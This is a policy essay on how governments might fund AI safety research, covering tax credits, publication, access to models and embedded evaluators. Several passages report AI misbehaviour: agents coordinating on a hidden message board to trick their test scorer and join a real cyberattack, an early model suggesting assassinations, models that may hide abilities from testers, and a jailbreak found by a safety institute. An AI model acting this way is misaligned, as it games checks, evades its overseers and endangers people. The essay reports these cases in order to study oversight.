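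France's general research credit has a different flaw, which is that it gives companies with large research budgets little incentive to expand them. It pays 30 percent of a company's research spending up to €100 million and 5 percent above that, according to *Essay on the State of Research and Innovation in France* (2016). A company that spends €150 million would collect €32.5 million, but its next euro of research would earn only five cents. A similar credit for a frontier developer would cost the government a lot and prompt very little extra research. The essay doubts that French companies' research has grown in line with the tax advantage, but it is a general commentary and does not estimate how much research they would have done without the credit.

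The comparison with orphan drugs suggests a better design. A government can tell in advance that companies will neglect a rare disease because it has few patients. A funder could look for similar neglect in AI by checking which safety topics a developer has never staffed or published on, and subsidize only those. Additionality would probably be higher for research on whether a model hides its abilities from testers than for research on whether it gives customers correct answers.

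Some of the extra research may also come at the expense of other laboratories. *Basically Trapped* (2025) models an economy in which a government subsidises the research of established companies. These companies do more research but also bid up the wages of skilled workers. The most productive companies in applied research gain, while less productive ones and those that specialise in basic research find it harder to make a profit.

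The model covers research in general, and many AI safety laboratories are non-profits, so it applies only loosely to AI safety. Still, a university competing with a developer for the same few specialists faces similar pressure. If half of the $10 million of extra research in the table came from hiring people away from universities and non-profits that could not replace them, the field would gain only $5 million of work, at a cost of $2.50 or more per dollar of work gained.

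### Is it really safety research?

An auditor can confirm that a developer paid a salary or ran 1,000 chips for a week, but would find it much harder to establish what the work was for, because alignment research often makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Under the American proposal's eight headings, research on how people work with an AI system might qualify even if its purpose was to build a better coding assistant.

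*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what companies do in this position. China gave large tax cuts to companies that spent more than a certain share of their sales on research and development, with the share depending on how large those sales were. Some companies reached the required share by reporting administrative expenses as research, as Chen and colleagues explain in an earlier summary. Using tax records, they estimate that this relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the research spending that companies reported.

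Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's research would raise its productivity by 9 percent, and that modest benefits to other companies would be enough to justify the programme.

American developers face different tax rules and auditors, so the 24.2 percent rate may not apply to them. But even a much lower rate would undermine the example in the table, because the company's extra $10 million is less than 7 percent of the $150 million it reports and could all be relabelled product work.

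If the American credit applied to all spending, it would also create a threshold like the Chinese one. A company that spent $150 million on safety research last year and plans to spend $149 million this year would get nothing. If it could relabel $2 million of other spending as safety research, it would get almost $38 million.

Chen and colleagues find that thresholds work better than ordinary credits where relabelling is common. One plausible reason is that a company gains from every dollar it relabels under an ordinary credit, but gains nothing under a high threshold if it relabels too little to reach it. A threshold set at last year's spending lacks this advantage because any growing company will clear it.

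Arbel says that he and Eyal-Cohen have designed audits to prevent relabelling. He also argues that developers already invest as much in capabilities as they want to, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into capability research. This is a fair answer to the fear of diversion, but a company can relabel work without diverting anything. It can do exactly the product work it had planned, describe it as safety research on its tax return and collect the subsidy. The scheme doesn't have to be elaborate, because reasonable people disagree about where safety research ends.

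The tax service would have trouble telling safety research from other work. Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel accept this, and would start with broad categories of spending and refine them over time. A government could do better by asking companies to describe each project before it begins, then having technical staff at a body such as CAISI interview the researchers on a random sample of projects. The interviews would help because an engineer would find it harder than an accountant to claim that product work, such as making a chatbot faster, reduces catastrophic risk.

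Computing power makes the accounting harder still. The ordinary US research tax credit can cover rented computers, but not if the claimant is their "primary user". In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise this rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) agrees that a company can reserve capacity in someone else's data centre without owning it in substance. If the Treasury relaxes the rule, both capability and safety research will become cheaper, and only a separate safety credit would favour safety research.

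### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Research can be genuine safety work and still make AI more dangerous. Guest and colleagues argue that society should want safeguards to improve faster than dangerous capabilities do, and they describe several ways alignment research could upset that balance.

Alignment techniques that make a model more helpful bring in more customers, whose money pays for training the next, more capable model. A more useful model can also help the developer's own engineers build its successor.

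Safety researchers sometimes also give capability researchers ideas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside a trained model, which could help reveal deception. Some capability researchers, cited by Guest and colleagues, said interpretability work had inspired their method for letting models handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidents matter little overall, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose. At a frontier developer, though, the safety team may share an office with those people.

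Even warnings can backfire by convincing people that AI will be powerful and that they should build it first. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks helped inspire, to varying degrees, the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

A different problem arises when a model does what a user wants and the user wants something terrible. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI trained an early version to be as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a subsidy for "alignment" that covered only the first stage of training would have funded it.

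Later training can make a model refuse its users, but it does not protect against misuse by the developer or by someone who steals the model. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. A research funder cannot carry out most of their remedies, which include preventing malicious groups from getting enough computing power to build such models and securing existing models against theft.

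A funder has more control over which topics it supports. Guest and colleagues recommend looking for work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much more useful it makes models. Their examples include discouraging models from seeking power, detecting when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way, and building small models with deliberate faults to study how alignment fails. They say experts disagree about such lists, so they would also ask applicants to explain in detail how a project reduces risk and invite critics to challenge the explanation.

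Before paying, a funder can read an argument about a project's likely effects, but it will rarely be able to observe those effects, because a developer's next model draws on thousands of ideas and nobody records which came from the safety team. Defenders can reasonably reply that developers will find most capability improvements anyway, while safety improvements are scarcer. Guest and colleagues remain confident that well-chosen alignment work does much more good than harm.

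### Results that the developer keeps to itself

Haykel argues that a duty to publish would let outsiders judge whether the tax credit was paying for meaningful research, but they could judge only what the developer publishes. If a developer runs ten experiments and publishes three, neither the tax service nor a rival's safety team will know about the other seven.

The results that companies don't share may include some of the most valuable. Arbel observes that a company has a reason not to share a safety method that gives it a market advantage. Companies may also withhold embarrassing results, such as evidence that a best-selling model deceives people.

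Withholding embarrassing results also makes the published ones less informative. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is deceptive, and that each test catches a deceptive model half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the developer runs one test and always publishes the result, a clean report lowers the chance of deception to 11 percent. If it instead runs four independent tests and publishes one clean result if it gets any, a deceptive model has a 94 percent chance of passing at least one, so the published report lowers the chance of deception only to 19 percent.

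A public register could expose selective reporting. The developer would list each publicly funded experiment before running it, and could not claim the money until it had reported a result. If it registered four tests and reported only one, anyone could see that. The register would not include tests the developer had already run with its own money, so a government would still need the right to ask about those.

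Sometimes the developer will have a good reason not to publish. Guest and colleagues suggest that when a finding also helps to build dangerous capabilities, researchers might share it only with people working on safeguards, though they warn that this makes it harder for others to check. The American proposal allows redactions for security, but a company could also use them to hide something embarrassing or a trade secret. The government should therefore see the full result and decide on redactions itself.

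For commercially valuable methods, Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest prices, so that an inventor earns something when rivals copy its work. This might persuade some companies to publish. But a rival could use the method while training a private model, and the inventor could not easily find out.

### When a contract leaves something open

So far the developer has taken the money and quietly done what suited it. The relationship can also break down in public when the two sides disagree about who controls a model, as happened between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). In that case, the department was buying AI services, not safety research.

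In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that once it had acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

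Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. In early March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. WKNO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first acted against Anthropic.

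The contract covered the two forbidden uses. The trouble came from related questions, such as who decides whether an operation is forbidden and what happens if the model refuses a request. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed to two incidents. Claude had declined to help one agency's researchers with their questions, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. Officials feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

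This is a dispute about residual control rights, because Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will do in situations that no contract mentions. Justice Department lawyers also complained of hidden information, arguing that an AI model is so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate it as it would a piece of hardware.

The Pentagon had other suppliers, unlike the power plant that depended on a single coal mine, and it had powers that no ordinary customer has. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a defence law to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A developer that depends on government business is therefore also vulnerable to hold-up.

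The courts have not settled who was right. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. The government had argued that it was responding to the refused contract terms, not to the company's opinions (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one, under a different law. The majority read that law as requiring no hostile intent and found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

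Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have told the court the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. A developer worried about the ruling might also hesitate to accept public money for safety research that requires it to build something dangerous.

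Suppose a government pays a developer to remove a model's safeguards and measure how well the model can attack a water network. When the test ends, an intelligence agency may ask to keep the model for its own operations. The developer could object that it agreed only to a safety test, and the agency could reply that the contract doesn't forbid other lawful uses. To avoid this, the contract should state who may use the model and for what, appoint someone outside both organisations to settle disagreements, and set a date for deleting the model.

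## How does dependence on developers' models and money affect each option?

A government that doesn't want to pay a frontier developer can give the research to a university, a contractor or its own staff. But if the research needs the developer's model, the developer still has the residual control rights over that model and can decide who may examine its internals, for how long and on what terms.

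Some research hardly needs the developer's cooperation. A psychologist who studies how people react to chatbots can use an ordinary account. But a team that wants to know why a model learned to deceive people needs the model's training records, which normally exist only inside the company.

### What each level of access allows

| Level of access | What researchers can use | What they can find out |
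|---|---|---|
| Public | The released product, or a paid connection for sending it many questions automatically | Whether it gives dangerous or misleading answers in normal use |
| Early or unrestricted | A model before its release, or a version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who stole it or got round the safeguards |
| Internal | The model's parameters, its internal activity, or copies saved during training | Whether it conceals abilities, and when a fault first appeared |
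| Employee-like | Training data, code, internal records and staff | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether the company follows its own safety rules |

Testing a model through public access can make it look safer than it is, because safeguards may block requests that the underlying model could carry out. Explaining a fault takes much deeper access than finding one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

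Researchers start with different levels of access to developers' models depending on how their work is funded. A grant holder normally has public access and whatever else the funder can arrange. The UK AI Security Institute offers Alignment Project researchers credits for querying models, but credits alone don't let them examine a model's internal workings. A tester hired with a voucher usually sees only the product its customer bought. A contractor may have its own agreements with developers. In that case the government is buying access as well as skill, and the contract should cover what happens if a developer withdraws that access. The institute's own staff have priority access to leading models.

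### How a developer can hold up a project

Suppose a public laboratory spends £600,000 on tools that read one model's internal activity for signs of deception. The findings would be worth £1 million to the public if the laboratory could publish them in full. Once the tools are ready, the developer says it will renew the laboratory's access only if it can approve every report. The laboratory expects the developer's cuts to reduce the value of the findings to £400,000. But it has already spent the money, and the tools don't work on any other model, so it accepts.

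The project has lost £200,000 instead of gaining £400,000. A laboratory that expected this would not have started. The developer may have found a genuine trade secret in the first draft, so it need not have planned this outcome.

The laboratory would be in a stronger position if it could adapt the tools to a rival's model for £300,000 and get equally valuable findings. It could then gain £700,000 without the first developer, so it would reject any terms worth less than that. Because £700,000 is more than the original £600,000, the project would be worth starting even without a guarantee of access. Governments therefore have a good reason to fund tools that work on several models, even if they cost a little more to build.

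### Access by agreement

The British and American institutes need developers' consent to test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both. Not every developer has wanted outside testing. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the two institutes and several private evaluators as outside testers, but another company had commissioned no outside tests before release.

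Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows that an agreement with a developer may guarantee little. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round GPT-5.5's safeguards, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's account.

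An institute unhappy with its access to a company's model can complain publicly, but it will need that company's cooperation for the next model. Its government may also restrict it, as when the White House stopped CAISI from publishing assessments.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

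OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that the investigators found about 1,200 of them had discovered an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually took part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for ways to trick the system that scored their cybersecurity tests, and that the attack became part of that search. Some agents accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group.

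Hugging Face could have used its own records to study the break-in, but not the agents' reasoning or most of their planning. OpenAI published its own report, which covered the whole two-month episode in less depth.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company let it cover only the week of the attack. The investigators first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all the agents' messages and files in that time, the three investigators would have had to get through about eight a minute and do nothing else.

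They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the AI often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. More time or a different model for the analysis would have helped with this problem.

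The investigation is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that developers will grant it voluntarily. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so it had less to lose by inviting outsiders to explain it. A company would have less reason to invite them if no one outside had noticed its agents misbehaving.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

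The promises did not settle who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

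Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

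Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the AI arrangement's independence, because a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

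Redactions can matter even when the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions, as an earlier project with METR shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence concerned unreleased models, so nobody with only public access could have made that estimate.

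METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that full details would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, increasing the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable defence, but readers cannot test it without seeing what Anthropic removed. A public institute with security clearance could read both versions and report whether the redactions were justified.

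OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

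Apollo can query copies of models saved during training and see code, datasets and the models' recorded reasoning. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and it can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but that promise is hard to enforce because an embarrassing document about an unreleased model will often contain intellectual property.

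The restrictions on interviews may matter more than those on documents. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

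Employees may also hesitate to volunteer concerns after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The dismissals may discourage other researchers whichever account is right.

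In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than an independent assessment.

Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. Government grants could help other evaluators do the same, but would not guarantee them access to developers' models.

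### Access by law

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in a stronger position. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the rules, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

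A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to make hold-up expensive for it.

The Commission's power to demand access to developers' models makes its €9 million of safety contracts more useful. FAR.AI cannot force a developer to open its model, but the Commission can, and it could appoint FAR.AI's specialists to carry out the evaluation. The power helps grant holders much less, because it gives them no right of access. Confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission and its experts can publish, and courts have had little time to decide how much access developers must give.

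American states have started by requiring disclosure. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe to what extent they used outside evaluators, but as passed it does not require them to hire any. Developers can redact trade secrets, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A state law that requires an outside audit goes further, but its effect depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does both, the law recreates the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The law also needs to define what the auditor can see, because a certificate based only on documents the developer selected would be weak evidence.

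| Route | Who can refuse access? | Who can publish? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AISI and CAISI | The developer | The institute, within the agreement and its government's rules | Mainly bad publicity |
| EU AI Act | The developer cannot lawfully refuse a valid demand | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
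| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary | METR, with narrow redactions | METR can object publicly |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, beyond the scope it has agreed | Mostly the assessors, with redactions and limits on what staff tell them | Apollo can explain how the limits affected its work |
| California's SB 53 | The developer need not admit an evaluator | The developer, which publishes its own documents | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

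Lawsuits can also reveal what a developer would rather keep private, because a court can order it to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and they are a slow way to do research.

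### When developers help to pay

Developers also contribute to public research programmes. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project, so the industry's total share is larger.

At the average award of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. Its involvement might lead the programme to replace some projects with ones that are less awkward for developers and half as valuable. But the programme would have to replace about 24 of the 60 before the public lost more than it gained, so on these numbers refusing the money would be a mistake.

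The answer changes if developers' influence affects the most important projects. Suppose an investigation into how a leading model evades its developer's safety tests is worth five times as much as an ordinary project. Replacing three such investigations with ordinary projects would cancel the benefit of OpenAI's money. There is no evidence that this has happened, but influence of that size would be hard to detect. Applicants could also cause the same loss by avoiding topics they expect a funder to dislike.

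The Alignment Project's independent selection panel and its many other funders offer some protection against developers' influence. But each funder could score proposals by its own criteria, and the advisory board that the UK government announced includes a Google DeepMind scientist. Neither the announcement nor the project's website sets out a rule to keep developers from influencing the choice of topics. Under one simple rule, developers would pay into a common fund before applications open and take no part in selection.

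Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends much more heavily on developers. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints what appears to be the government's own description. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and look to provide access to its models.

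At the credits' stated value, the two companies are providing up to two thirds of the lab's £300 million. If the lab could get equally useful services elsewhere for 40 percent of that value, the companies' contribution would be worth £80 million, or 44 percent of a £180 million total. That would still be a large gift, and access to the most capable biological models may be worth more than the credits, because the lab might not be able to buy that access anywhere.

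The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Neither task requires it to find faults in its donors' models, so it would make sense for the AI Security Institute, which has a separate public budget, to keep testing whether those models could help an attacker. If the lab took over that work, its donors would be helping to pay for tests of their own models.

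The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit. It has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and the third sector, and has said it will give details later. The published description sets no rule on whether the companies can influence the lab's topics or review its findings before publication.

People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). This is a good reason to publish the agreements with both companies, so that outsiders can see what each company received in return for the credits, although it is not evidence that Anthropic got special treatment.

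The credits could cause hold-up even if neither company tries to influence the research. If the lab builds its threat-detection system around one company's model, replacing that model will be expensive. Having two large donors helps, as long as the lab regularly checks that its software works with both companies' models.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A university can study the model's internal activity, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking permission. It can also keep the same version for years, whereas a developer can change or retire a private model halfway through a project. Open-weight models are therefore especially useful to grant holders, who have little power to negotiate access.

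Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best proprietary ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. That estimate is now a year old and compared released models, but developers also use models they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. A safety researcher with only open-weight models is therefore further behind the most capable models than a comparison of released ones would suggest.

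For much research, it hardly matters if the model being studied is a few months behind the newest. A method for detecting deliberately planted deception can be tried on an older model, and a result about training in general may hold for many models. But a government that wants to know whether the newest model can take over a company's network has to test that model. Researchers who download a model's parameters also don't get the training data or the developer's internal records, so they may be unable to explain how a fault arose.

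Open-weight models can also reduce a researcher's exposure to hold-up. In the earlier example, the laboratory could spend the first £450,000 developing its tools on an open-weight model and publish the results. It would need the developer's permission only for the last £150,000 of work. If the first stage had paid for itself, continuing would be justified even if the laboratory could publish only the redacted findings about the private model, because they would be worth £400,000 and the remaining work would cost £150,000.
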